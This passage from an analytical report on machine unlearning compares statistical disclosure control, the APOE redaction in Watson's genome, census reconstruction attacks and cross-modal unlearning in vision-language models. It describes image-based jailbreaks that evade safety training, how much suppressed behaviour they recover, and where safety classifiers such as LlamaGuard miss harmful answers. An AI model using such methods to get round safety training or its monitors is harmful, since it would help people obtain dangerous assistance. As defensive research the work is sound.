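The row for North totals 20 and shows 7 and 5, so the hidden number for potteries must be 8. The agency therefore has to hide a second number in the row, say the 5 for breweries, so that readers know only that the two add up to 13. But readers can still get the 8 from the potteries column, because 16 − 6 − 2 = 8. If the agency also hides South's 6 for potteries, readers can recover it from South's row and then get the 8 from the column. Once the agency hides South's number for breweries too, readers can't work out any of the four hidden numbers, and North's potteries could be anything from 0 to 13.

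Denning and Schlörer explain that hidden cells fall into blocks of 2^m, where m is the number of attributes in the table. Four cells are hidden in a table with two attributes and eight in a table with three, and all but one of them may be harmless. In this example, the agency hides three figures that nobody wanted to hide, a third of the nine in the body of the table. Two of the three county figures for breweries are hidden because of one pottery.

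If the agency used East in place of South, the three extra cells would hide sales of 10 million instead of 20 million. But East's figures are small, which limits the possible values of the secret figure. East's potteries and North's together make 10, so North's can't exceed 10. The two breweries cells add up to 8, so North's breweries can't exceed 8, and its potteries must be at least 5. The range shrinks from 0–13 to 5–10. The agency would keep more useful data but get weaker protection, and any developer choosing what to add to a forget set would face the same trade-off.

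The workshop's developer might likewise have to remove the clear glaze's recipe or the purchase orders, although neither is a secret. But an agency can work out which other cells to withhold because it knows every total and how they add up. Nobody has comparable equations for the facts in a trained model.

### Before publication or at each question

An agency can build its control into a table's design by hiding cells before publication, or it can decide whether to answer each question as it arrives. Denning and Schlörer divide controls of the second kind into those based only on the current question, like the rule about small groups, and those that use a record of earlier questions. Dobkin and colleagues argue that the record is essential, because whether an answer is safe depends on what the user already knows. Ordinary file permissions, which allow or forbid access to one item at a time,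 can't account for this.

A control at design time can use slow, careful analysis because it runs only once, but its designers have to guess what people will ask, and it goes out of date as the records change. A control at query time can adapt, but it has to be quick. Denning and Schlörer describe one such system, the audit expert by Chin and Özsoyoğlu, which stores every answered question about sums as a row in a matrix and refuses the next question if its answer would isolate one person. The computation grows with the square of the number of people in the database, so the system is practical only for small databases. It guards only against exact disclosure, so it would have released all three figures that narrowed down Dalton's salary. Which questions it answers also depends on chance, since answering a question of little value early on can prevent it from answering a more useful one later.

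Unlearning is closest to a design-time control, while an output filter is a query-time control. Most simple filters check only the current request. A filter that kept a history could catch some trackers, but it would miss two people who split the questions and compared answers afterwards.

Complete detection is computationally hard. Denning and Schlörer count 2^M tables for a database with M attributes, and more than a million different totals for a single table with four rows and five columns. Finding the largest set of statistics that an agency can safely release is NP-complete, meaning that no known method stays fast in every case as the problem grows. The UC Davis group says the same of inference in general and doesn't attempt complete detection. Its system looks for five types of inference and aims to make attacks harder, so that a user has to ask more questions and the unusual pattern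 is easier to spot.

The other defence was to add noise to the answers. Denning and Schlörer judge that simple restrictions combined with simple noise can protect many applications well enough. They say a system must also give the same answer each time a question is repeated, or the questioner can average out the noise. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so an unlearned model that gives varying answers has the same weakness. If its wrong answers vary and the right one recurs, the rival can find the right one by repeating the question and counting the answers.

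### The gap in James Watson's genome

In 2007, scientists in Houston gave James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, a disc with the sequence of his genome. He agreed to make it public except for one gene, APOE. Variants of this gene are linked to Alzheimer's disease, which is incurable and had killed one of his grandmothers, and Watson had asked not to know his result, according to the news report *James Watson's genome sequenced* on BioEd Online. The data's record at the DDBJ, Japan's public DNA archive, confirms that APOE was the only part left out.

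The information would have mattered to him. Two single-letter variants determine which of the APOE gene's three common versions a person carries. According to *Challenges at the APOE locus*, one copy of the riskiest version, APOE*4, raises the risk of an Alzheimer's diagnosis about threefold in people of European ancestry, and two copies raise it about twelvefold.

Leaving out the gene did not hide it, because nearby stretches of a chromosome tend to pass from parent to child together. Chromosomes exchange pieces over many generations, but an exchange seldom falls between two points that are very close, so people who share a variant at one point often share the variant next to it. Geneticists call this correlation linkage disequilibrium. *The Chills and Thrills of Whole Genome Sequencing* (2013) gives a formula for it. If two variants are independent and have frequencies p and q, a chromosome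 carries both with probability pq. With linkage disequilibrium, the probability is pq + D, where D measures the correlation.

Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that 15% of chromosomes have APOE*4 and 20% have a certain marker nearby. If the two were independent, 3% of chromosomes would have both. If D is 9 percentage points, 12% have both, so 60% of the chromosomes with the marker also have APOE*4, compared with about 4% of those without it. Since everyone has two copies of the chromosome, the chance of carrying APOE*4 is 84% for someone with the marker on both copies and 7% for someone with it on neither, compared with 28% for someone whose markers are unknown. This channel is probabilistic, so it can't prove whether an individual carries APOE*4, but Watson could still learn from it much of what he had asked not to hear.

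The geneticists Nyholt, Yu and Visscher pointed this out in a letter to a journal. *Routes for breaching and protecting genetic privacy* (2013), a survey of attacks on genetic data, says they restored Watson's APOE status using markers 15,000 letters away from the missing gene. In the letter, however, they demonstrated the prediction on another scientist, Craig Venter, whose genome was also public, and did not print a result for Watson. The published case therefore shows that nearby markers carried information about the missing gene, without relying on Watson's actual result.

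After the letter, the publishers of Watson's genome removed a segment of two million DNA letters around the gene. The gene is about 3,600 letters long, so protecting it took a deletion more than 500 times its size. Most of that segment has nothing to do with Alzheimer's disease, and researchers lost access to the other genes in it.

The accuracy of such a prediction also depends on what other people have measured. Filling in missing variants, known as imputation, requires a reference panel, a set of complete genomes in which the correlations are visible. Radmanesh, Devan and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of imputation to infer unobserved APOE epsilon alleles*, note that imputation from HapMap, an early public panel, cannot recover the two letters that define the APOE versions. Someone using only HapMap might have thought Watson's gap secure, but data from a study that had measured both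 APOE and its neighbours would have shown that it wasn't. A redaction can fail years after publication, when better reference data appears. The same could happen to an unlearned model if someone published a dataset that linked the facts it kept to the facts it lost.

Deleting a person's entire genome may not be enough either. *Routes for breaching and protecting genetic privacy* describes how deCODE Genetics, an Icelandic company, combined its reference panel with the country's family records to infer variants for 200,000 living people who had never given it DNA. According to the survey, this works only in a narrow range of circumstances, mostly for people with many descendants.

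A later study comes closer to the situation of a trained model. Some online services impute missing variants in the partial genomes that researchers send them, returning the completed results but keeping their own reference genomes private. *Reconstruction of private genomes through reference-based genotype imputation* (2023) found that users could recover portions of the private genomes from these results, without signing the agreements that direct access usually requires.

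Watson's redaction could be repaired because linkage disequilibrium generally weakens with distance along the genome. His publishers could therefore redact a wide margin around the APOE gene and expect the variants beyond it to reveal little about APOE. A language model's weights have no known ordering of this kind. A developer can discover that the purchase orders are closely related to the Harbour Green recipe only by trying to work out the recipe from what remains.

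## The census reconstruction experiments and the dispute over them

For about fifty years, statistical agencies assumed that tables of totals reveal less than the individual records behind them. The US Census Bureau relied on this assumption in 2010. It released individual records only as a 10% sample, altered some of the values, and gave no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people. But it published detailed tables for census blocks, its smallest geographic areas, and some blocks have only one resident.

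The Bureau also protected the tables by swapping some households' records with those of similar households nearby before counting, to create doubt about whether a record in a given block belonged there. It considered the full file of swapped records too revealing to publish, but it considered tables made from that file safe. Both judgements could be right only if nobody could reconstruct the records from the tables.

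### A block of seven people

*Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale, 2018) shows how to reconstruct the individual records of an invented block from published statistics. In the example, the agency publishes the figures below and withholds any figure that describes only one or two people.

| Group | People | Median age | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
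| Everyone | 7 | 30 | 38 |
| Female | 4 | 30 | 33.5 |
| Male | 3 | 30 | 44 |
| Black | 4 | 51 | 48.5 |
| White | 3 | 24 | 24 |
| Married | 4 | 51 | 54 |
| Black and female | 3 | 36 | 36.7 |

Multiplying each group's mean age by the number of people in it gives the sum of their ages. The four Black residents' ages add up to 194 and the three Black females' to 110, so the fourth Black resident is a male aged 84. The three males' ages add up to 132 and their median is 30, so the other two are 30 and 18, and both are White. The White residents' ages add up to 72, so the White woman is 24.

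One of the three Black females is 36, the median of her group, and the other two have ages that add up to 74. The median for all Black residents, 51, is halfway between the two middle ages. One of these is 36, so the other is 66, and the third Black female is 8. Only people aged 15 or over can be married. The ages of the six residents old enough add up to 258, and the four married residents account for 216, so the two single adults' ages add up to 42. Only 18 and 24 fit.

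A reader now has the age, sex, race and marital status of all seven people. Garfinkel and colleagues solved the same equations with free software in about two seconds on a 2013 laptop. Withholding more figures adds less protection than one might expect. Removing the line for Black females leaves two solutions, and removing the lines for males and females leaves eight, but four of the seven people appear in all of those eight.

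### The attack on the 2010 census

The Bureau tried this on its own data. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2025) used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to reconstruct the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not) of each of 308.7 million people. They turned every published count into an equation and used a commercial solver to find records that satisfied all the equations.

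One block in Alabama had 16 residents, and exactly one set of 16 records fits its tables. That set includes only one man aged 67 to 69, who is White and not Hispanic. Anyone who knew his name, address and age could therefore learn the race recorded for him in the census file.

The block tables put ages into 38 bands, which are single years up to 21 and mostly two to five years wide after that. Two of the tables give the exact number of males and females in each band, so the reconstruction always gets sex and age band right and can be wrong only about race and ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues calculated how much any two solutions for a block could differ. The 70% of inhabited blocks that have only one solution are home to 97 million people, and every reconstructed record in them is right. Across the country, at most 20.1% of the records can be wrong on any value. This calculation uses only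 published tables, so an attacker could do it too and would know which blocks were exact.

A reconstructed record is "exactly right" if it is identical to a record in the swapped file, with ages grouped into bands. Compared with the original census answers, 91.9% of the reconstructed records are right when age is matched by band, but only 46.6% when it is matched exactly.

The result also depends on how many tables the attacker combines. An earlier run with 32 tables gave a single solution in 65% of blocks. Adding two more tables on race exposed another 14.3 million people.

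### Putting names to the records

The reconstructed records have no names, so an attacker needs a list of names with addresses, sexes and ages. For each person on the list, the attacker looks for a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age, then copies its race and ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues call each match a putative re-identification, and count it as confirmed if the copied values agree with the person's census answers.

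They tried it with two lists. The first combined commercial databases from around 2010. Its data were poor, and only 37% of the entries matched the census on person, block, sex and age band. The second, taken from the census itself, simulated an attacker with perfect information about everything except race and ethnicity.

| Attacker's list | People linked to a record | Links with the right race and ethnicity | Share of the list confirmed |
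|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial data | 57.9% | 41.2% | 23.9% |
| Census data | 97.0% | 77.9% | 75.5% |

Much of the criticism concerns older figures, which the Bureau released in 2021 during a lawsuit. In these, 46.48% of reconstructed records matched someone in the block on age, sex, race and ethnicity, and the Bureau claimed to have used commercial data to re-identify 16.85% of the population. The 46.48% match rate is much lower than the later 91.9% mainly because the earlier matches required nearly exact ages instead of age bands.

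### How much guessing would recover

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never compared its results with random guessing. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people whose ages and sexes followed the national distribution. A randomly chosen combination of age and sex matched someone in the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right in 77.8% of cases. Combining the two rates gives a match rate of 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's 46.48%.

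Ruggles and Van Riper also cited a test in which the Bureau swapped half of all households before running the attack. The match rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%, which suggested to them that most of the matches were due to chance.

Abowd and colleagues reply that the simulation exaggerates chance because many random combinations can match the same person, while their own method uses each person only once. They calculate that raising the share of swapped households from 5% to 50% lowers agreement with the original answers from 91.1% to 62.6% when ages are grouped into bands. In blocks with fewer than ten people, the simulation got age and sex right only 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau's older reconstruction got all four values right just over 20% of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper attribute that 20% to the chance of picking the right year within a five-year age group, but this implies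 that the tables had already revealed nearly everything except the exact year.

Still, the critics were right to ask for a baseline, and the Bureau's later results support much of their criticism. Abowd and colleagues tested guessing that everyone has the most common race and ethnicity in their block. With the census list, this guess was right for 76.6% of the people linked, while the reconstruction was right for 77.9%. With the commercial list, the guess did better than the reconstruction, at 45.9% compared with 41.2%.

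*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) applied the same guess to a version of the 2010 data that the Bureau had protected with its new method for 2020, which adds random noise to the counts. The guess was right 75% of the time on average for 98% of people, and nearly always right for 11%. The noise barely changed these results. The guess needed only an address, whereas the Bureau's attack also needed age and sex. Francis concluded that the Bureau was measuring privacy badly and had not shown that it needed the noise. He didn't conclude that the noise had failed, because the Bureau intends its data to support such inferences.

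### Reconstruction without identification

Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, accept that reconstruction is possible but argue that this was not a new discovery. In a Manhattan block with 50 women aged 22 to 24, the tables show that 44 are White, 43 of them not Hispanic, so one is White and Hispanic. Five are Asian, and the block has no Hispanic Asians. The tables show two Hispanic women in all, so the second must be the one remaining woman, whose race the census lists as "other". They say anyone can use the same arithmetic, without a solver, to reconstruct every resident in 88% of inhabited blocks. They doubt that the Bureau could have missed this in 2010, and think it probably published the tables because it considered the risk of identifying anyone very small.

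Muralidhar and Ruggles object mainly to the step that attaches names. Suppose a block has ten White, non-Hispanic women aged 22 to 24. An attacker can assign the ten names to the ten records in any order, and the Bureau will confirm all ten matches, although nothing links a particular name to a particular record. Only 17.4% of people have a combination of sex and age group that is unique in their block. Muralidhar and Ruggles therefore argue that most of the 97% of people linked to a record were assigned to it at random. They also call the confirmation circular, because the identifier it checks came from the attacker's own list.

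This objection is correct about the word "identification", since the attacker supplies the names and the attack can add race and ethnicity. But adding them may still breach confidentiality if the attacker couldn't have learned them otherwise. Abowd and colleagues respond to the point about the ease of reconstruction by arguing that a simple attack is more worrying because more people can carry it out.

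### The people whom guessing misses

Abowd and colleagues propose counting an inference about a person as a breach if the same tables wouldn't have revealed it had the census left that person out. Suppose a block has nine White residents and one Asian resident. Guessing "White" for everyone is right nine times out of ten, and it would work nearly as well for any of the nine if that person hadn't answered the census. But if the Asian resident hadn't answered, the tables would have shown nine White people and nobody would have guessed "Asian", so an attacker who gets that person right must have used that person's answer.

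Repeating the census without each person in turn would take too much computing, so Abowd and colleagues looked at the people for whom the difference should be clearest. In blocks with only one solution, they selected people who were unique by sex and age band and whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one in the block. The census list contained 3.4 million such people.

For this group, the reconstruction gave the right race and ethnicity for 95.2% of the people it linked to a record. Always guessing the most common values was right for 2.5%, and guessing at random in proportion to the block's makeup was right for 20.2%. With the poor commercial list, the reconstruction was right for 95.4% of a much smaller number of people. The paper's abstract overstates the result by giving 95% accuracy for all 3.4 million, since the attack linked only 2.4 million of them to a record and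 was right about 2.3 million.

This result answers the objections about chance and random assignment, because each of these people can match only one record and guessing nearly always fails. It also shows that swapping gave them little protection. But it doesn't show that the attack would reveal anything more sensitive than race, which Ruggles and Van Riper note is often available from public sources such as voter registration. Abowd and colleagues say that they used race only as an illustration and that similar attacks might reveal that a couple is in a same-sex marriage or that a child is adopted, but they haven't demonstrated this. Muralidhar and Ruggles point out that the census publishes no comparable breakdown of family relationships by sex, age and race for each block, so many different solutions would probably fit the tables.

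### Noise for the 2020 census

For 2020, the Bureau replaced swapping with a method based on differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues had proposed in 2006. In its basic form, it limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any published result:

P(result with your record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without your record)

The same limit applies if the two probabilities are swapped. The agency chooses ε, and a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. When ε is 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by at most a factor of 1.11. Someone who knows every other record and initially thinks there is a 50% chance that yours is in the data can become at most 52.5% sure that it is.

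According to Muralidhar and Ruggles, the Bureau started with an ε of 4.2 and released trial data, which users found too inaccurate. It then raised ε in steps to 39.91, which allows a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷. It also used a relaxed version of the guarantee. At that setting, the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing, so the case for the method depends on how well it withstands actual attacks.

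Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 method to the 2010 data and repeated their attack. They also tested swapping at two rates. The table gives the results for the same 3.4 million people, using the census list.

| Protection | People linked to a record | Right race and ethnicity | Share of links right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 tables as published | 2,418,000 | 2,301,000 | 95.2% |
| Swapping 5% of households | 3,194,000 | 3,111,000 | 97.4% |
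| Swapping 50% of households | 2,014,000 | 1,568,000 | 77.9% |
| 2020 method | 671,000 | 147,000 | 21.8% |

The 2020 method reduces the attack's accuracy to about that of proportional guessing. Swapping half of all households leaves the attacker right three times out of four, and Abowd and colleagues found that it also damages most statistics more than the 2020 method's noise does. They also considered withholding small counts, as the Bureau had done in 1980. Those rules would have removed up to 87.7% of the block tables that states use to draw voting districts, and without complementary suppression they still would not have guaranteed protection. The comparison is good evidence that the 2020 method protects against this particular attack, but with ε so high, it can't rule out that a better attack would succeed.

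The noise also made the block data less accurate. Each block's total population and number of adults were exact in 2010, but Muralidhar and Ruggles report that in 2020 they were exact only for whole states. The tables for people and for housing no longer agreed, so some blocks appeared to have residents but no households, or children but no adults. Francis found that the error in the count of each block's largest racial and ethnic group had a standard deviation of 2.8 people in the smallest blocks and 4.0 in the largest. An error of three people hardly matters in a block of 500, but it can make the figures for a block of five useless.

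Even a small ε would not stop inferences that hold whether or not someone takes part. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents told the 2020 census that they were White, so anyone can guess a resident's race with 96.7% confidence, even if that resident refused to answer. The same applies when facts about one person can be inferred from other people's records, as with Bob and his infected household in the no-free-lunch argument.

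### The ban on noise for 2030

The Bureau can no longer use this method for new releases. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, prohibits adding noise to any statistics the Bureau publishes. The ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), dated 17 August. Under the order, the Bureau must protect people by making figures less detailed, for instance by rounding or grouping them, and may withhold figures only as a last resort.

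This rules out the methods of both 2010 and 2020. If the Bureau published the 2010 tables again without swapping, the attack would recover people's actual answers in every block where the tables have only one solution. To prevent this, the Bureau will have to publish less detail. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) quotes a researcher who is worried about neighbourhood figures and says those for rural communities may become unpublishable. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, expects less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. The Bureau calls the order a positive shift and says it responds to concerns that noise made the figures less accurate and less trusted.

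Quinterno (2026) reports in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* that the order has already disrupted planning for the 2030 census and indefinitely delayed some results of the Bureau's large annual survey. In August, the Bureau was still working out how to implement the order. It plans to publish trial data in mid-2027 and use public comments to help decide how to protect the 2030 census.

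### Baselines for an unlearned model

Across everyone on the census list, the reconstruction beat the majority guess by 1.3 percentage points, but among the 3.4 million people who stood out from their neighbours, the margin was more than 90 points. An unlearned model's average score on a test can mislead in the same way if most of the questions have answers that anyone would guess. The informative questions are about whatever is unusual in the recipe.

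The developer also has to choose a model to compare with the unlearned one. It could be a model trained on everything except the recipe, which is the closest equivalent of a census with one person left out, or a model trained on none of the workshop's files. If the unlearned model gets no closer to the recipe than the first model but much closer than the second, the purchase orders and kiln logs probably explain the difference.

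The census test would allow that leak because it measures only what a person's own record adds. That is reasonable for a census, which is meant to let people learn about groups. But the workshop wants to keep its recipe secret, no matter which file reveals it. The source doesn't matter for hazardous knowledge either, so in both cases the baseline should be what someone could work out without the model.

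Testing each input pathway separately would repeat the Bureau's mistake of assessing each table separately. A model's answers to text questions might narrow the possible recipes to twenty, and its answers about photographs might also narrow them to twenty, with only one recipe on both lists. A tester should therefore pool the answers from every pathway and count the recipes that fit them all.

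## Harmful requests: unlearning in text tested with images, and the reverse

Researchers can test whether a removal carries over from one input pathway to another by unlearning something in one modality and then asking for it in the other. Several studies have done this with harmful requests, such as asking for help with fraud or weapons. They report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

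### The case for text alone

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) argued in *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?* that unlearning in text should be enough. Since pictures and words both end up in the same "language space", a language model that has learned not to continue harmful text should also stop when the harmful content comes from a picture. The alternative, collecting harmful examples for pictures, audio, video and all their combinations, is expensive and will always leave gaps.

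They tested this on two open VLMs with 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6. They unlearned using only written questions and answers, changed only the language model, and then attacked with pictures. In one set of attacks, Jailbreak in Pieces, the picture supplies the harmful subject and the accompanying text looks innocent. LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate on this set fell from 75.7% to 7.5%, as judged by an automatic classifier. On a broader set of image attacks it fell from 37.5% to 1.8%. Three volunteers who didn't know which model had written which answer found a similar drop on Jailbreak in Pieces, from 92% to 7.7%. After text unlearning, all the automatically judged attack success rates were below 8%, and LLaVA-1.5 answered ordinary questions about pictures as accurately as before.

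Chakraborty and colleagues also tried unlearning with harmful pictures. It took more than six times as long as unlearning with text and worked less well, leaving a 28% attack success rate on Jailbreak in Pieces. They concluded that pictures add nothing to unlearning, but the comparison was uneven because the picture training used one small set that contained only pictures of text, while the written examples covered many kinds of harm. When they instead fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 to refuse a more varied set of image attacks, the success rate fell to 7.9%, almost the same as with text unlearning. The variety of the examples may therefore have mattered more than whether they were text or images, and Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the weaker result to poor coverage.

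### Three ways to join pictures to text

The 2024 study tested only one direction, from text to pictures. In July 2026, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tested both directions on three VLMs with different fusion designs:

- LLaVA-1.5 uses a simple projector, two small layers that fit the picture's vectors into the prompt next to the words.
- InstructBLIP has a bottleneck called a Q-Former, which compresses every picture into 32 tokens before the language model receives it.
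- IDEFICS keeps the picture's vectors out of the prompt. Instead, extra cross-attention layers, spread throughout the language model, let the text draw on the picture at many depths.

LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP have about 7 billion parameters and IDEFICS has 9 billion. For all three, Balaji and colleagues used the same training loss as the 2024 study:

L = −0.5 × L(harmful answer) + L(refusal) + drift on ordinary inputs

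L(answer) is large when the model assigns the answer a low probability, so the first term performs gradient ascent on harmful answers. The second trains the model to refuse the same requests, and the third penalises any difference from the original model's predictions on ordinary inputs. Both studies trained only a small add-on module, so anyone with access to the module can undo this training by switching it off.

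### Results in both directions

Balaji and colleagues ran unlearning on 1,500 harmful written exchanges and tested with 500 pictures from FigStep, a set of harmful requests shown as pictures of text. For the reverse, they ran unlearning on 1,500 attacks that combine pictures and text, and tested with 72 written questions, six on each of 12 topics from those attacks.

They scored the answers in two ways. Refusal-word matching counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains one of 28 phrases such as "I cannot". The other uses LlamaGuard 4, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. The table gives the attack success rates before and after unlearning.

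| Unlearned with | Tested with | Model | Refusal-word matching | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Pictures | LLaVA-1.5 | 85.6% → 0.9% | 33.8% → 0.4% |
| Text | Pictures | InstructBLIP | 96.6% → 4.4% | 12.4% → 0% |
| Text | Pictures | IDEFICS | 92.6% → 0% | 0.3% → 0% |
| Pictures | Text | LLaVA-1.5 | 73.6% → 40.3% | 36.1% → 13.9% |
| Pictures | Text | InstructBLIP | 95.2% → 3.1% | 15.3% → 2.8% |
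| Pictures | Text | IDEFICS | 100% → 31.9% | 31.9% → 9.7% |

Text unlearning brought the success rate with pictures below 5% on every model. But LlamaGuard had found almost nothing harmful in IDEFICS's answers even before unlearning. IDEFICS rarely refused, so its answers may have been harmless because it couldn't read or follow the pictures. *MSTS* (2025), a test suite for VLM safety, calls models "safe by accident" when they avoid harm only because they don't understand the request. The IDEFICS result is therefore weak evidence that unlearning carried over from text to pictures.

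Unlearning with pictures worked much better against picture attacks than against written questions. Picture attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, as measured by refusal-word matching. Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how they fuse images and text, arguing that the bottleneck ties the two closely together, while LLaVA's projector lets the language model process them partly separately. This is plausible, but the study has only one model of each design, and the three models also differ in their image encoders and training. The samples are also small. LlamaGuard's percentages for LLaVA, IDEFICS and InstructBLIP after unlearning correspond to 10, 7 and 2 questions out of 72, so LLaVA and IDEFICS differ by only three questions.

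The asymmetry between the directions is also hard to interpret because the two directions used different training and test data. The picture attacks came from a collection of jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's safety training. A model might learn to recognise the style of such attacks but not recognise a plain question on the same topic. Studies of facts about people have found the opposite asymmetry, so text unlearning doesn't always carry over better than picture unlearning.

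Balaji and colleagues also repeated the picture unlearning on one component at a time. Changing only the image encoder or only the fusion component did not affect answers to written questions. They take this as evidence that the harmful behaviour resides in the language model, but a question without a picture doesn't use those components, so changing them couldn't have affected the answer. The picture attacks are better evidence. On LLaVA, their success rate, measured by refusal-word matching, fell from 64.1% to 59.9% when only the encoder changed, to 41.3% when only the projector (the fusion component) changed, and to 0.3% when only the language model changed.

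### Why the two measures disagree

After picture unlearning, the attack success rate for LLaVA on written questions is 40.3% by refusal-word matching and 13.9% by LlamaGuard. One reason for the gap is that gradient ascent can leave a model producing nonsense. LLaVA often repeated the question several times or claimed not to understand it. Refusal-word matching counts these useless answers as successful attacks because they contain none of its 28 phrases. Some of the 72 questions also ask about legitimate industrial or academic uses of a dangerous subject, so answering them isn't always harmful.

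LlamaGuard makes the opposite mistake and misses many harmful answers. Balaji and colleagues had three people rate 250 answers each, without knowing which model had written them or whether it had undergone unlearning. The three had 175 answers in common and all agreed on 111 of them. Their ratings confirmed the improvement, with unlearning lowering the attack success rate by 36 percentage points.

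| Compared with the human raters | Refusal-word matching | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers that were harmful | 69% | 90% |
| Harmful answers that it flagged | 72% | 51% |

LlamaGuard flagged only 26% of the harmful answers written after unlearning. Unlearned models often comply partially or subtly, and the classifier tends to miss such answers. It is therefore least reliable on the answers used to judge whether unlearning worked. LLaVA's true rate on written questions is probably between the two figures.

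LlamaGuard can also be too strict. Chakraborty and colleagues found that an earlier version sometimes flagged a model that had read out the harmful text in a picture, then stopped without following it. *Metric Unreliability in Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) describes current evaluation practices for VLM unlearning as inconsistent.

### Requests shown as pictures of text

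FigStep uses a single style for its requests. Balaji and colleagues therefore made 90 new pictures of text in more varied styles, on topics the text unlearning had covered, and tested the text-unlearned models on them.

The paper reports that attackers recovered 58–69% of the suppressed behaviours, but elsewhere it gives a success rate of 19.2%. The higher figures come from refusal-word matching, which gives 57.7% for InstructBLIP, 64.4% for IDEFICS and 69.2% for LLaVA. The 19.2% is LlamaGuard's figure for InstructBLIP alone; its figures for LLaVA and IDEFICS are 16.3% and 39.4%. The claim that most of the removed behaviour came back therefore depends on refusal-word matching, which counts nonsense as success. But LlamaGuard's figures are probably too low, because it misses so much after unlearning.

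Even the lower figures show that the FigStep results were falsely reassuring, since success rates there, as judged by LlamaGuard, were at most 0.4% after the same unlearning. It is less clear that the pictures themselves caused the failure, because the new requests also vary in wording and the study didn't test them as typed text. Some might have worked in that form too. The study also doesn't report how the original models responded to these pictures, so there is no baseline for the term "recovered". The sample size is uncertain, because most of the percentages are impossible with 90 pictures, though all six fit a set of 104.

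Attacks on models that haven't been through unlearning can also succeed more often when the instructions are presented as images. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found this in most of the scenarios it evaluated from an existing safety benchmark.

### Unlearning only the most influential blocks

Balaji and colleagues propose a remedy called CrossInf. They assume that some parts of the language model matter more for transferring unlearning across modalities, and they apply unlearning only to those parts. They divide the model into blocks, each consisting of one component of one layer, such as the query projection in layer 15.

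CrossInf first calculates how training on each forget-set example would change each block. It then does the same for a small set of harmful examples in the other modality, but never trains on them. A block gets a high score if the two sets of changes are strongly related:

S = Σ |G_other C⁻¹ G_forgetᵀ|

Each row of the matrices G_other and G_forget summarises one example's effect on the block in two numbers. C adjusts for the size and correlation of those numbers in the forget set, and the sum runs over every pair of examples. The developer ranks the blocks by score, freezes all but the top 10%, 30% or 50%, and runs unlearning as before. With 100 forget-set examples and 50 from the other modality, scoring took less than two minutes per model.

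Measured by LlamaGuard, CrossInf nearly closed the gap from pictures to text. LLaVA's success rate fell from 13.9% to 1.4%, which is one question out of 72, and the other two models fell to zero. Refusal-word matching showed no such improvement, with LLaVA going from 40.3% to 43.1%, InstructBLIP from 3.1% to 5.9% and IDEFICS from 31.9% to 27.8%. Ordinary unlearning had cut IDEFICS's accuracy on harmless picture questions from 23.7% to 11.5%, but with CrossInf it was 31.7%, higher than before unlearning.

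For pictures of text, the result depends on how many blocks the developer keeps. The paper's headline figures use whichever setting worked best for each model on this test. The settings from its main experiments, 50% of blocks for LLaVA and 30% for the others, did much worse. The table gives success rates measured by refusal-word matching.

| Model | Ordinary unlearning | CrossInf, main setting | CrossInf, best setting |
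|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 57.7% | 63.5% | 13.5% |
| IDEFICS | 64.4% | 22.1% | 3.8% |

The middle column is the fairer estimate because a developer can't choose the best setting for an attack that nobody has tried yet. LlamaGuard's rate is 0% for every entry in both CrossInf columns, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks. If LlamaGuard misses 74% of harmful answers and its errors are independent, it would miss five out of five harmful answers 22% of the time. With unlearning in only 10% of IDEFICS's blocks, 98.1% of its answers contained no refusal, and LlamaGuard flagged none of them. Many of those answers were probably nonsense or evasions, which prevent harm but aren't the informed refusals that the training aimed for.

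CrossInf also needs some harmful examples in the other modality to score the blocks, though it doesn't train on them. A developer who hadn't thought of a pathway would have no examples from it.

### Mixing text and pictures

Later work supports part of the 2024 argument. In *Words Before Pixels*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote unsafe picture requests as text by replacing each picture with a description, then compared unlearning with the different versions. They used LLaVA-1.5 and the newer InternVL3, and measured how often a model refused unsafe requests or gave an irrelevant answer.

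For LLaVA-1.5, the rate was 28.7% before unlearning. Unlearning with 1,000 examples that included their pictures raised it to 35.3%, while using 1,000 text versions raised it to 58.8%. Adding 500 examples with pictures to the 1,000 text versions raised it to 97.5%, but a mixture of 500 of each reached 46.6%. Text alone therefore worked best at 1,000 examples, and much of the larger mixture's advantage may have come from its size.

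The choice of examples to convert to text also mattered. When Yao and colleagues converted the half whose pictures most affected the training loss, the rate reached 97.6%. Converting a random half gave a much worse result on their combined score for unlearning and usefulness. But even with the better method, the model refused or gave irrelevant answers to 30.5% of safe requests, compared with 10.6% originally. Part of the method's success may therefore come from making the model less likely to answer requests in general.

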